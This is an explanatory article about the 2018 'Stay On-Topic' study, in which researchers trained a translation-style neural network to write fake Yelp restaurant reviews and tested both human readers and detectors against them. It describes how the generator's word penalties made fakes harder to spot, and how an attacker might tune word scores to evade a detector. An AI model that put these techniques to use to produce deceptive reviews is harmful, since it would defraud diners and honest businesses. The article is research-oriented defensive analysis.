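# N. Asokan and the 2018 study of machine-generated fake restaurant reviews

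## Fake reviews and the first neural generator, up to 2017

In 2018 four computer scientists in Finland and Japan showed that a neural network, trained overnight on one PC, could write fake restaurant reviews that readers could barely tell from real ones, though software could still detect nearly all of them. *Stay On-Topic* (Juuti, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes how they fitted each fake to a named restaurant, which the best earlier generator did poorly. Mika Juuti and N. Asokan worked at Aalto University in Finland, Bo Sun and Tatsuya Mori at Waseda University and other Japanese institutes. Asokan, a specialist in systems security, had co-founded Aalto's Secure Systems Group and co-led it until 2019. The study was part of the group's project on deceptive text, which Aalto describes as work on methods "for both offense and defense." The researchers devise attacks on existing detection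 schemes, then try to make the schemes more resistant. The project also covers hate speech and ways of disguising a writer's style.

### What a fake review is worth

"The motivation is, of course, money," Juuti said in Aalto University's *You can't tell whether an online restaurant review is fake*. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), Michael Luca estimated that one extra star on the review site Yelp raises a restaurant's revenue by 5–9%. Good restaurants tend to attract both stars and customers, so he had to separate the effect of the rating from that of the restaurant's quality. Yelp rounds a restaurant's average rating before displaying it, so two restaurants with almost the same average can show different ratings. Luca compared those differences with revenue records from Washington State. He found the effect only in independent restaurants, not in chains, which customers already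 know by name.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, found that Yelp's software had filtered out roughly 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. Chains were less likely to cheat, and restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to. Restaurants received more negative fake reviews when competition increased. Luca and Zervas used filtered reviews only as a proxy for fake ones, since filtering doesn't prove that a review is fake, but separate data on businesses caught soliciting reviews in a Yelp sting supported their main results. Later experiments had the same limitation because no better label was available.

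In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) use a model of demand on Amazon to estimate that fake reviews shift sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and leave shoppers worse off, mainly by leading them to make worse purchases.

### Crowdturfing, with and without the crowd

A business that wanted many fake reviews once had to hire people to write them. Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Serf and Turf*, called this trade crowdturfing, a blend of "crowd-sourcing" and "astroturfing" (disguising a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous one). A customer, such as the owner of a new restaurant, pays an agent to run a campaign. The agent splits the campaign into small tasks, each of which is to post one glowing review, and assigns them to workers. The workers send back links or screenshots, which the agent passes to the customer. Once the customer is satisfied, the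 agent pays the workers.

Wang and colleagues gathered the public records of the two largest marketplaces they knew of, both Chinese. A forum post on the bigger site cost 27 cents on average. The sites kept a fifth of the money, and customers accepted only a little over half of the work. The researchers put total spending at more than $4 million in five years, though their itemised figures for the two sites add up to about $3.2 million. Crowdturfing got past many security tools of the time because it used real people to post, and those tools were designed to detect bots.

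A passable fake Yelp review costs much more than a forum post. Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, cite an earlier estimate of $1 to $10. Their own sample of 20 posts on a forum for search-engine manipulators gave an average price of $19.60. Juuti and colleagues attribute the high price to the review sites' filters, which raised the standard a fake has to meet. Hired writers who receive a job together also tend to post together, and detectors pick up the burst.

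Replacing the workers with a text generator removes both limits. Each additional review costs almost nothing, so a campaign can grow to any size, and a script can release the reviews at whatever pace looks natural. The agent still needs accounts to post from. Yao and colleagues at the University of Chicago left reviewer histories, posting dates and internet addresses out of their attack, and the 2018 team assumed that an agent could easily open many accounts. Yelp pointed to that gap in its statement in Engadget's *AI writes Yelp reviews that pass for the real thing* (2017), noting that the Chicago study dealt only with text, while Yelp's software uses "many signals beyond text-content alone". The objection is fair, because careful timing removes only one of the behavioural signals.

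### A generator that writes one character at a time

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word or character, given the text so far. After "the service was grea", a well-trained character model puts nearly all the probability on "t". To generate text, the program draws a character at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

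The Chicago team's language model was a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts. It was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes text in order and keeps a running summary, so a word near the start of a review can still affect the end. An LSTM that generates text in this way uses only its own earlier output as input. The 2018 team adopted the encoder-decoder design from neural machine translation, in which one network (the encoder) processes an input such as a French sentence, and a second (the decoder) produces the English with the encoder's summary as an extra input.

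Yao and colleagues trained their LSTM on 617,000 five-star restaurant reviews, about 304 million characters, from a dataset that Yelp had published. At each step the network predicted the next character, and training adjusted its weights to reduce the error. Markers at the start and end of every review let the model learn where to begin and stop. Training took about 72 hours on a machine with one graphics card. Ben Zhao, a member of the team, said in the World Economic Forum's *Why AI could be your business's toughest customer* (2017) that someone "reasonably technically proficient" would need "not very long at all" to build something similar.

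A setting called temperature controls how often the generator picks less likely characters. The network gives each possible next character a score *s*, and the character's probability is proportional to e^(*s*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If only two characters are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being picked at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.9% at 0.1. Low temperatures therefore produce predictable, repetitive prose. One review generated at 0.1 used the words "always great" three times in two sentences. Text generated at 1.0 was livelier and had more mistakes, such as "It was so delicious that I didn't spell it!!"

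This procedure does not tie a review to a particular restaurant, so a second program edited the drafts. It collected food-related nouns from existing reviews of the target restaurant, or of similar restaurants if the target had none. It identified these nouns with WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. It then replaced the food nouns in each draft with nouns from the target's list, preferring words of similar meaning. This changed at least one word in 98.4% of the reviews.

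### What detectors and readers missed

Researchers score a detector, human or automatic, by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are fake, and recall is the share of fake reviews that the detector flags. The F-score is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which stays low unless both are high.

If 20 of 100 reviews are fake and a reader flags 25, of which 10 are fake, the reader's precision is 10/25, or 40%, recall is 10/20, or 50%, and the F-score is 0.44. The reader passes the other 75 as real and is right about 65 of them, out of 80 real reviews, which gives an F-score of 0.84 for the real reviews. The class-averaged F-score is the mean of the two, 0.64. Averaging matters when fakes are scarce, because a reader who flagged nothing would be right about 80 of the 100 reviews but would score 0 on the fakes and 0.89 on the real reviews, for an average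 of 0.44.

Yao and colleagues first tried older defences. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on 77 features of wording and style, using reviews that Yelp had filtered out as examples of fakes. On a mixture of real reviews and reviews generated at temperature 1.0, it flagged 58% of the fakes. Its precision was only 18% in a mixture where about 12% of the reviews were fake, so its flags were not much better than random picks. The team tested this stand-in, trained on the past decisions of Yelp's filter, and not the filter itself, although Scientific American's *Could AI Be the Future of Fake News and Product Reviews?* reported that Yelp's own filter had struggled. A plagiarism checker did not help either. When the team set it to let 95% of real reviews through, it let through 96% of the generated ones.

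For the reader study, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a restaurant's name and description and 20 reviews, up to five of them generated, and marked any that looked fake. The team discarded six of the 600 responses because the workers had failed to mark gibberish planted as a check. In the remaining 594, the attacker did best at temperature 0.7, where the readers' precision was 40.6% and their recall was 16.2%, meaning they missed about five fakes in six. To the team's surprise, repetition bothered readers much more than small spelling and grammar mistakes, so the more error-prone text generated at high temperatures fooled more of them.

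Yao and colleagues call the reviews "largely indistinguishable" from real ones for human readers. That is about right for recall, because readers flagged only around one review per survey. But their precision was three times the 12.5% expected from random flagging, given that one review in eight was fake on average.

In a second survey, with 395 usable responses, workers rated from 1 to 5 the usefulness of every review they had believed was real. Generated reviews averaged 3.15 and real ones 3.28. Excluding the fakes that workers had detected somewhat inflates the generator's score, though the undetected fakes are also the ones that earn an attacker money.

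### A detector built on lost detail

The team's own defence exploits the fact that a network of fixed size cannot retain everything about hundreds of millions of characters. The generator's output therefore differs from human writing in the fine pattern of which characters follow which, even where vocabulary and tone match. The defender trains two language models, one on known generated reviews and one on real reviews. Each model assigns a probability to every character of a suspect review, given the characters before it. The detector averages log(*P*_fake / *P*_real) over the review and flags the review if the average is above zero, which means that the model of fake text fits it better.

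Trained on 120,000 generated reviews and as many real ones, this detector reached an F-score of 0.98 on text generated at temperature 1.0. The classifier based on wording and style, retrained on the same data, scored 0.55. With only 1,000 known fakes, the new detector still scored 0.80. A detector trained on high-temperature text also worked on text from lower temperatures, which helps the defender because attackers have reason to prefer high temperatures. However, the method requires the site to have already identified a sample of the attacker's reviews by some other means.

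An attacker could respond with a larger network that loses less detail. Yao and colleagues found that going from 1,024 to 2,048 units per layer lowered detection performance by 2.7% but raised training time by 435%. They also proposed that sites set a minimum review length, because a longer review gives the detector more characters to average over. A minimum of 300 characters, well below the average of 483 in the Yelp data, raised the F-score from 0.80 to 0.86, though it would also block honest one-line reviews.

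These arguments rest on cost, which falls over time. Zhao acknowledged to Scientific American that searching for such flaws was "just a short-term fix", because better hardware and more data would let future models capture the missing properties. In the World Economic Forum piece, Zhao set the more modest goal of deterring all but the most determined attackers. The Chicago team also argued that a generator working in whole words would be no harder to catch than one working in characters, because it would have many more words to model and would lose even more detail. The team did not test this, and the 2018 generator worked in words.

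### Garlic knots for sushi

The 2018 team addressed a cruder fault in the Chicago model, one that diners could notice without statistics. The model drifts off topic, so a review for a Japanese restaurant in Las Vegas might mention an Italian restaurant in Baltimore. Yao and colleagues intended the noun swap to fix this, but it ignores the words around each noun and can miss some nouns altogether. When Juuti and colleagues applied it to a review for a Japanese restaurant, it changed "garlic knots for breakfast" to "garlic knots for sushi". It replaced "breakfast", which was harmless, and kept "garlic knots", which didn't fit a Japanese restaurant.

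Juuti and colleagues regard such mixtures as one of the main clues people use to recognise a fake. An encoder-decoder model offered a way to avoid them, because it can process the restaurant's name, city and type of food before it produces the first word.

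## 2018: generating reviews that fit a given restaurant

A translation network learns from pairs of sentences, one in each language. *Stay On-Topic* treats a restaurant's details as the sentence to translate and a review of that restaurant as the translation. Training works as long as the first helps to predict the second, even if their meanings differ. A restaurant's name and type of food help to predict what diners write about it.

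The team used Yelp's public dataset, which lists each restaurant's name, city, state and food tags (short labels such as "Gastropubs"), along with its reviews and their star ratings. They paired each review with a "context", which gave the rating and the restaurant's details in a fixed order. For example, the context "5 Public House Las Vegas NV Gastropubs Restaurants", where 5 is the number of stars, is paired with a review that praises the food and service, calls the place pricey but worth it, and ends, "I would recommend the bone marrow and sampler platter for appetizers." The team obtained 2.9 million pairs from the dataset. They treated all the reviews as written by people, since nobody had yet reported machine-written reviews on a large scale.

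In training, the network learns to predict each word of a review from the context and the words before it. The probability of a whole review of *n* words is the product of these predictions:

*p*(review | context) = *p*(*w*₁ | context) × *p*(*w*₂ | context, *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ | context, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

The Chicago generator had no context term, so only swapping nouns afterward matched a review to its restaurant. In the translation model, the context can affect every word.

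Juuti and colleagues give an example for a five-star breakfast diner called Gina's Place. The generated review calls it "The best breakfast place in Cleveland" and recommends the homemade eggs Benedict. The context included Cleveland but not the eggs, so the network supplied a dish that goes with diners and breakfast, with no way to check that Gina's Place serves it. The Chicago method had an advantage here because it took its nouns from the target restaurant's own reviews, where there were any. The 2018 model could draw on a particular menu only if its training reviews linked certain dishes to the restaurant's name.

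Including the star rating in the context also saved work. Yao and colleagues had trained separate models on five-star, three-star and one-star reviews, but a single translation model could generate positive reviews of a customer's restaurant and negative ones of its competitors.

### Why plain translation fails

Translation software normally searches for the most probable output. This works for translating between French and English because a sentence has only a few good translations. But a restaurant has many plausible reviews, and the most probable one is bland. When the team generated reviews this way, 43% of them began with "Great food".

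Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, had described the same fault in chatbots. Their network, trained on film subtitles, ranked "I don't know" first among its replies to "How old are you?", well above "Twenty-five". Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know", but the phrase fits almost any question, while specific answers split the remaining probability. Similarly, "Great food" fits nearly every five-star review, while a mention of bone marrow fits very few.

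The 2018 team kept the search for likely words but changed the scores it used, rather than drawing at random as the Chicago generator did.

### The penalties

The basic correction is a single formula:

log *p̃* = log *p* + λ*q*

Here *p* is the network's probability for a word, and *p̃* is the adjusted score that the search uses instead. The value of *q* is 1 if the word gets a penalty and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a negative number that sets the size of the penalty.

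Suppose that a review can start with either "Great", with a probability of 0.9, or "Lovely", with a probability of 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30, so "Great" scores higher. If λ is −5 and only "Great" is penalised, its score drops to −5.11 and "Lovely" scores higher, although the network still assigns it one-ninth the probability of "Great". If both words or neither are penalised, "Great" still scores higher.

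A penalty of −5 divides a word's probability by *e*⁵, or about 148, so a penalised word can still rank first if it was more than 148 times as likely as every unpenalised alternative before the penalty. This lets the program keep words that grammar or a name requires. After "Las" in a review of a Las Vegas restaurant, the program would probably still choose "Vegas", whereas an outright ban would force it to write something absurd.

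The program chooses which words to penalise at random, selecting each word in the vocabulary with probability *b*. Juuti and colleagues describe *b* as roughly the proportion of novel words in the output, and λ as the importance of using only novel words. *Stay On-Topic* includes sample reviews of a P.F. Chang's restaurant in Scottsdale, Arizona. With λ at −5 and *b* at 0.3, the sample begins "Love love the food here!" and continues with plain, fluent praise. With *b* at 0.7, it begins "Still haven't ordered an entree before but today we tried them once", which is less predictable but makes little sense. One sample per setting is weak evidence, but one would expect this difference from the formula, because when most of the vocabulary is penalised, the search often ends up with a word that fits badly. The lower value of *b* produced NMT-Fake*, the variant that online workers later found hardest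 to detect.

A second penalty applies to the opening, where the sameness was worst. It starts at −5 and shrinks by a third with each word, so after five words it is about −0.66, which only halves a word's probability.

The idea came from Li and colleagues, who had penalised replies that were common whatever the question. When applied to a whole reply, the penalty also discouraged ordinary fluent English and produced ungrammatical sentences, so they restricted it to the first few words. They reasoned that the first words largely determine the rest of a sentence, and that grammar tends to break down towards the end. On the film subtitles, this raised the share of distinct word pairs in the output nearly fivefold. The 2018 team faded the penalty out gradually, while Li and colleagues used a sharp cut-off because they had found that a gradual fade worked no better. A bigger difference is that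 the 2018 team penalised words at random, whether or not they were clichés. This is simpler because it needs no second model to measure how common a phrase is, but it also penalises words that a sentence needs.

The program also penalises words that the review has already used, which discourages repetition like the "always great" in the Chicago model's low-temperature output. Pronouns, conjunctions and punctuation marks get only half of any penalty, because English text needs them often. With λ at −5, the program chooses a penalised "and" if it is at least about 12 times as likely as the best unpenalised word, instead of 148 times.

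Finally, the program can add typos and spelling mistakes. The Chicago generator produced these on its own because it spelled every word letter by letter. A model that picks whole words from a list mostly spells them correctly, so the team had to add mistakes afterwards.

### Training time and cost

Training took eight passes through the data at an average of 72 minutes each, or 9.6 hours in total. The Chicago model took about 72 hours, so the reduction was 87%, close to the 90% that *Stay On-Topic* states. The Chicago model was trained with 20 passes of about 3.6 hours each. The 2018 model used fewer passes, and each took a third as long, even though its dataset had nearly five times as many reviews.

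Yao and colleagues had expected a word-based network to need more memory and computation, because it has more options at each step. But a word-based network makes roughly a fifth as many predictions per review, since the average review in the Chicago training data has about 92 words and more than 480 characters. The two teams used different machines, software and networks, so their times don't show how much of the saving came from the switch to words.

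The team estimated that the electricity for training cost about $1.30. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that implies an average draw of just under 700 watts, which is if anything high for a PC with one graphics card. The estimate excludes the computer, the accounts and the labour of setting everything up. The Chicago team cited prices of $1 to $10 for a hired review, so the electricity cost about as much as one review at the low end of that range.

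### Comparing the two models' perplexity

*Stay On-Topic* also compares the two approaches by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next. The paper reports a perplexity of 25 for the translation model and 90 for the earlier approach. A perplexity of 25 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely options.

Such figures are directly comparable only if both models predict the same units. A word model chooses among many thousands of words at each step and a character model among fewer than a hundred characters, so the character model normally has the lower raw figure even if it produces worse text. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit text, therefore recommends either giving all models the same vocabulary or dividing the total score by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every model.

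The perplexity of 90 can hardly be per character. Yao and colleagues kept only plain ASCII text, which has 95 printable characters, so blind guessing would score about 95. The figure is presumably per word. A character model's perplexity per word is its perplexity per character raised to the power of the average word length. In the Chicago data, words average 5.3 characters, including spaces, so 90 per word corresponds to about 2.3 per character, which is believable for a trained network. If so, the comparison is reasonable but still slightly favours the translation model, because that model receives the restaurant's details as a hint and counts punctuation marks, many of which are easy to predict, as separate words.

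Lower perplexity is weak evidence that a review will deceive anyone, so the 2018 team had to test its reviews on readers. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) examined versions of one network trained on the same documents with 85 different ways of splitting text into units. Even with scores divided by bytes, they found little relation between the models' scores on the text of four benchmarks and their performance on the tasks. The strongest correlation, on mathematics problems, explained less than a tenth of the variation.

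### What the attacker needs, and what the team released

The attack model in *Stay On-Topic* is ordinary crowdturfing, except that the generator writes the reviews instead of workers. *Stay On-Topic* assumes the agent can train on a site's public reviews and open enough accounts that per-account posting limits and history checks have no effect.

The assumption about data was safe, since Yelp offered millions of reviews for download. The assumption about accounts is more doubtful, and Yelp's objection to the Chicago study could also be raised against it. An agent who could open only a few accounts would gain little from an unlimited supply of reviews.

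The software was no obstacle either, because free translation libraries could already generate text to fit an input. Juuti and colleagues asked whether releasing large collections of text is itself a risk. The question was fair in 2018, when the reviews were the only thing an attacker needed that a general-purpose library did not provide.

The team planned to share its code with other researchers, and Aalto University's project page, *deceptive text*, lists source code beside the paper. The Chicago team had not been able to share its model or data, so the 2018 team had to replicate the 2017 generator before it could compare it with its own. It called the replica's output LSTM-Fake. According to Aalto University's *deception detection via text analysis*, the team built its generator to estimate how far automatic detection could counter such attacks. Sharing the code serves that purpose because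 a detector of the kind the Chicago team proposed must learn from known fakes. Withholding it would have delayed a capable attacker only slightly, since the paper describes the method and the main components were already public.

General-purpose language models have since made the method obsolete. For the 2026 conference paper *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach used six such models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, to produce more than 78,000 reviews of businesses and services. They gave the models written instructions rather than training them to write reviews. The instructions specified a positive, neutral or negative rating and one of 117 tones, and a one- or two-sentence summary of a real review replaced the context used in 2018. The range of tones and 50 differently worded instructions provided variety, so the researchers did not need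 to penalise individual words. To get spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the reviews, they asked the models to add them.

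## 2018: what readers and detectors caught, and the defences proposed

### Twenty readers and six kinds of fake

Juuti and colleagues first tested their reviews on 20 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, all native English speakers from the United States. Each worker saw 100 reviews, each with the restaurant's name and city, and marked them as real or fake. The workers knew that about half were fake. The fakes came from six variants of the generator, which penalised different shares of the vocabulary by different amounts.

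The workers recognised 50% of the 1,006 fakes, but they also called 37% of the 994 real reviews fake. Overall, they were right 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Over 2,000 judgments, a difference of that size is unlikely to be luck, so the workers noticed something in at least some of the fakes.

Readers' detection rates ranged from 40% to 57% across the six variants, according to a conference poster by Juuti and colleagues. The two variants that penalised only 30% of the vocabulary had the lowest rates, 40% and 45%. The other four penalised at least half of it, and their rates were between 50% and 57%. All six already penalised repeated words, the flaw that had bothered readers most in the Chicago study, and further novelty seems mainly to have produced odd phrasing.

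The workers flagged 40% of the reviews from the NMT-Fake* variant and 37% of the real reviews. The test included only 171 NMT-Fake* reviews, so the difference of three percentage points could easily be chance.

### Where the 47% comes from

*Stay On-Topic* summarises this result as a class-averaged F-score of 47%, against 42% for random guessing. Both figures cover the 171 NMT-Fake* reviews and all 994 real ones, so fakes make up about one in seven of the reviews counted, although they made up half of what the workers saw.

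The paper's exact detection rate of 40.4% means that the workers flagged 69 of the 171 fakes (the poster gives 68). They also flagged 371 real reviews, so their precision for the fakes was 16% (69 of 440 flags) and their F-score was 23%. They passed 623 real reviews and 102 fakes as real, which gives a precision of 86%, a recall of 63% and an F-score of just over 72% for the real reviews. The mean of the two F-scores is about 47%.

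Someone who tosses a coin for every review flags half of each group, or about 86 fakes and 497 real reviews. Precision for the fakes is then 15%, the share of fakes among all the reviews, and the F-score is 23%, the same as the workers'. For the real reviews, precision is 85%, recall is 50% and the F-score is 63%. The mean of the two F-scores is just under 43%, which the paper gives as 42%.

The workers therefore beat the coin only on the real reviews, and they did so by flagging less often. They called 38% of these reviews fake, compared with the coin's 50%. Someone who flagged 38% at random would also score about 47%, so the workers were even closer to guessing than the paper's comparison with 42% suggests.

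Judged by the accuracy of readers' flags, NMT-Fake* reviews were harder to tell from real ones than the fakes in the Chicago study, even though their detection rate was higher, at 40% compared with 16%. The 2018 workers expected half the reviews to be fake and flagged freely, but their flags on NMT-Fake* were hardly better than random. The Chicago readers flagged few reviews, but did so far more accurately than chance. The two studies used different readers and instructions, which limits the comparison.

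The press reported the share of fakes that fooled readers. "Up to 60% of the fake reviews were mistakenly thought to be real," Juuti said in Aalto University's press release. The 60% refers to the NMT-Fake* reviews, of which the workers accepted 102 out of 171. Juuti said "up to" because the share across all six variants was only 50%. The release left out that the workers accepted just 63% of the real reviews, which makes the result more impressive because readers trusted the best fakes almost as much as real reviews. Vice's *Researchers Developed a New, Even More Convincing Way to Write Fake Yelp Reviews* (2018) repeated the quotation, also without the figure for real reviews. It added that the researchers considered their detection tool better than what was available, but they had compared it only with classifiers they had trained themselves, not with the systems review sites use.

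### A second test, with trained readers

The team picked NMT-Fake* because it had the lowest detection rate of the six variants. Choosing this way tends to make the winner look better than it is, because with about 170 reviews per variant, some of the differences are luck, and a lucky variant is more likely to come first. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, warn against a similar mistake, tuning a system on the same data used to report its performance, and recommend tuning on separate data. The 2018 team in effect followed this advice by testing NMT-Fake* again on new readers.

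The new readers were 20 people with a computer science education and at least one university degree. They should have been hard to fool, because earlier work cited by Juuti and colleagues found that security researchers were harder to fool with machine-written Reddit comments than ordinary internet users were. The participants first practised on a set of reviews and compared their answers with the correct ones. Each then saw a screenshot of a real restaurant's Yelp page and two sets of 30 reviews for that restaurant. Each set had 26 real reviews and four fakes, a proportion the team based on the share of suspicious reviews on Yelp. The fakes were NMT-Fake* in one set and LSTM-Fake, from the team's replica of the Chicago generator, in the other. The participants knew that each set had four fakes and had to mark that many reviews.

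Someone who marks four of the 30 reviews at random finds an average of 0.53 fakes (4 × 4/30). The participants found an average of 0.8 of the four NMT-Fake* reviews and 2.5 of the four LSTM-Fake reviews. Because they marked exactly as many reviews as there were fakes, their precision and recall were equal, at 20% for NMT-Fake* and 61% for LSTM-Fake.

The difference between the two generators is far too large to be chance, even with 20 people. It is less clear whether the participants did better than guessing. They found 16 of the 80 NMT-Fake* reviews, an average of 0.8 each, and guessing would have found about 11. Juuti and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this result and random marking, and their poster describes the participants as "as good as random". But with a sample this small, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.1. At the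 top of that range, readers would find twice as many fakes as they would by guessing, but would still miss nearly three in four.

Nineteen of the 20 participants were not native English speakers and may have missed phrasing that a native speaker would find odd. This is probably not the main reason for the result, because they caught most of the LSTM-Fake reviews, and the native speakers in the first study also did little better than chance on NMT-Fake*.

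The length of the reviews is a more serious limitation. They all had between 10 and 50 words, while the average review in the Chicago training data had about 92. A short review leaves less room for digressions or contradictions. Even a 50-word review would usually fall short of the 300-character minimum that the Chicago team had proposed.

The result for LSTM-Fake is also hard to interpret, because 61% is far above the 16% that Yao and colleagues reported for the original model. Part of the gap comes from the design of the tests. The Chicago readers could flag as few reviews as they liked, while the 2018 participants had to mark four in 30. That requirement raises recall but normally lowers precision, yet the 2018 participants' precision was also higher, at 61% against 41%. Either the practice session helped them a lot or the replica was easier to spot than the original, which is quite possible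 because the team had to rebuild the model from the Chicago paper and e-mails with its authors. The study therefore shows that the 2018 generator fooled people more often than the replica did, but not how much better it was than the original. The 20% result for NMT-Fake* doesn't depend on the replica.

Juuti and colleagues suggest three reasons why NMT-Fake* reviews are hard to spot. The restaurant's details narrow the choice of words, the search favours natural-looking sentences, and the reviews seemed to them more coherent as stories. They did not test these reasons separately, for example by showing readers reviews generated without the restaurant's details.

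### Detectors that had learned from older fakes

The team then tested whether two classifiers trained on earlier kinds of fake review would recognise the new kind. It trained the first on 5,000 LSTM-Fake reviews and 5,000 real ones, using sequences of up to three characters, because Yao and colleagues had found that character patterns distinguished their generator's reviews from real ones. It trained the second on 100,000 reviews that Yelp had filtered out, most of them probably written by people, and 100,000 that Yelp had not, using LIWC, a commercial program that measures the share of a text's words that fall into various psychological categories. The team tested each classifier on 1,000 new reviews of each type in its training data and on 1,000 NMT-Fake* reviews.

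The first classifier could not distinguish the new fakes, NMT-Fake*, from human writing, and the second rated them as more similar to genuine reviews than to filtered ones. The team published these results as histograms of the classifiers' scores, without detection rates. It conjectured that such reviews "may go undetected on online review sites".

The first failure happened because a model that spells every word letter by letter leaves traces in its spelling that a model picking whole words doesn't. The transfer test is consistent with the Chicago team's prediction that word-based generators would be no harder to catch, because that prediction was for a detector trained on samples from the generator itself. But the test shows how much a detector depends on such samples.

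The second failure is weaker evidence, because Yelp's filter is an unreliable guide to which reviews are fake. Yelp also withholds its recommendation from reviews it considers unhelpful or that a business solicited, which need not be fake. Stony Brook University, which distributes one of the datasets the team used, calls the filter's decisions only "near" ground truth. For *Reviews in Motion* (2022), Amos, Maio and colleagues went back in 2020 to businesses whose reviews other researchers had collected in 2012. Of the remaining reviews that Yelp had not recommended in 2012, it now recommended 41.3%. Only 3.9% had moved the other way. The comparison leaves out reviews Yelp had since removed, which may include some of the most obvious fakes. Even so, many of the "fakes" in such datasets are probably honest reviews.

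The filter also doesn't seem to rely mainly on the text. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (2013), Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, who collected the 2012 data, tried to predict the filter's decisions. Using only wording and grammar, they were at most 68% accurate on a balanced sample, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of method was about 90% accurate on fake hotel reviews that researchers had paid Mechanical Turk workers to write. When Mukherjee and colleagues used reviewers' behaviour, their accuracy on the Yelp data rose to 86%. Similarly, Amos and colleagues found that when Yelp changed its decision on one review by an author with several, the author's other reviews usually had the same status as the changed one.

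A text classifier that learns from Yelp's decisions is therefore likely to be weak even against the reviews that Yelp filters, and its failure on NMT-Fake* is little evidence of how Yelp's own system would perform. An attacker's accounts might still reveal that the reviews are fake, a possibility the 2018 study left out.

### The AdaBoost detector

For its own defence, the team trained a classifier on the new fakes using AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Each weak classifier was a decision tree of depth two, which applies two yes-or-no tests to a review, such as whether a certain word appears more than twice, and then labels it "real" or "fake". AdaBoost builds the trees one after another, each time giving more weight to the reviews that the previous tree got wrong. The final label is a vote of all 200 trees, in which the more accurate trees count for more.

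About 283,000 features were available to the trees. About 23,000 were counts of single words, and 13 measured readability. Nearly all the rest were counts of short sequences of grammatical labels, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun, or of the grammatical relations between words. A tree of depth two tests at most three features, so the finished detector used no more than 600 of them.

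The detection software reached a class-averaged F-score of 97% on NMT-Fake*, the variant that readers found hardest. The most useful features were counts of very common items, such as punctuation marks, pronouns and articles, and a readability index based on word and sentence length. People rarely notice whether a review has slightly too many commas or too few pronouns, which helps to explain why the software caught fakes that readers missed. The generator's rules penalised pronouns and punctuation marks less than other words, which may have contributed to the differences between fake and real reviews, but the team did not examine this.

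Like the Chicago team's defence, the detector needs a sample of the attacker's own reviews to learn from. An attacker could also adapt without retraining the generator. When Juuti and colleagues added 5 to the score of the word "Mike", the name appeared in roughly 10% of the reviews, and they suggest that inserting chosen words this way could help fakes evade detection. An attacker who knew which common words the detector counts could presumably adjust those words' scores in the same way to bring their frequencies closer to those in real reviews. Arp and colleagues recommend testing any defence against an opponent who studies it for weaknesses, but the 2018 team did not test its detector this way.

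### When fakes are rare

A review site also can't tell from an F-score of 97% what share of its flags will be correct, because that depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a detector catches 97% of fakes and wrongly flags 3% of real reviews, which gives an F-score of 97% when half the reviews are fake. The table shows the results for 10,000 reviews as the number of fakes falls.

| Fakes in 10,000 reviews | Fakes flagged | Real reviews flagged | Precision | Class-averaged F-score |
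|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,850 | 150 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,300 | 1,261 | 261 | 83% | 94% |
| 100 | 97 | 297 | 25% | 69% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but in the last one, three out of four flags fall on honest reviewers, because 3% of 9,900 real reviews is far more than 97% of 100 fakes. Arp and colleagues call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. In their example, a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. With 100 harmless items for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

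The middle row matches the 13% of reviews that Yelp had filtered in the Stony Brook dataset. That figure covers every kind of suspicious review, whereas the AdaBoost detector was trained to recognise one kind of machine-written fake, which nobody had yet reported on a large scale. The last row, at 1%, is therefore closer to what a site would have faced in 2018, though even 1% may be too high.

A site could require stronger evidence before it flags a review. If 1% of reviews were fake, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 3% to about 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be correct, and it would probably miss more fakes. Alternatively, it could apply the text detector only to accounts that already behave suspiciously. If 13% of those accounts' reviews were fake, precision would return to 83%.

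### What the team concluded

Juuti and colleagues concluded that people need software to help them detect fake reviews, because "human users are ineffective in identifying" them. On its project page at Aalto University, the Secure Systems Group called automated text generation "a real threat" and said that machine-aided detection was necessary "now". In a press release, the university predicted that the number of machine-made fakes would increase substantially.

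They made more modest claims for the detector, which their poster lists as a "short term solution". Juuti said in Aalto University's *Information security researchers need to anticipate the next step of an attacker* (2019) that attackers change their behaviour to get past each new protection, so keeping a system secure takes constant work and is often "a real cat-and-mouse game".

Juuti and colleagues wrote that it is difficult to claim that a detector will work on kinds of fake it has not seen. In their transfer test, classifiers trained on older fakes had failed on the new ones. They called robust detection "still an open problem" and asked researchers to give it more attention.

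## 2019 to 2026: later tests, signs of real use and newer defences

### Deceptive or machine-written?

The 2018 detector recognised the output of one generator. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), Tommi Gröndahl and Asokan examined a more ambitious idea, a "textual lie detector" that would catch fake reviews, troll posts and fake news from the way people write when they deceive. They reviewed the earlier experiments and found no evidence that deception leaves a stylistic trace that holds across subjects.

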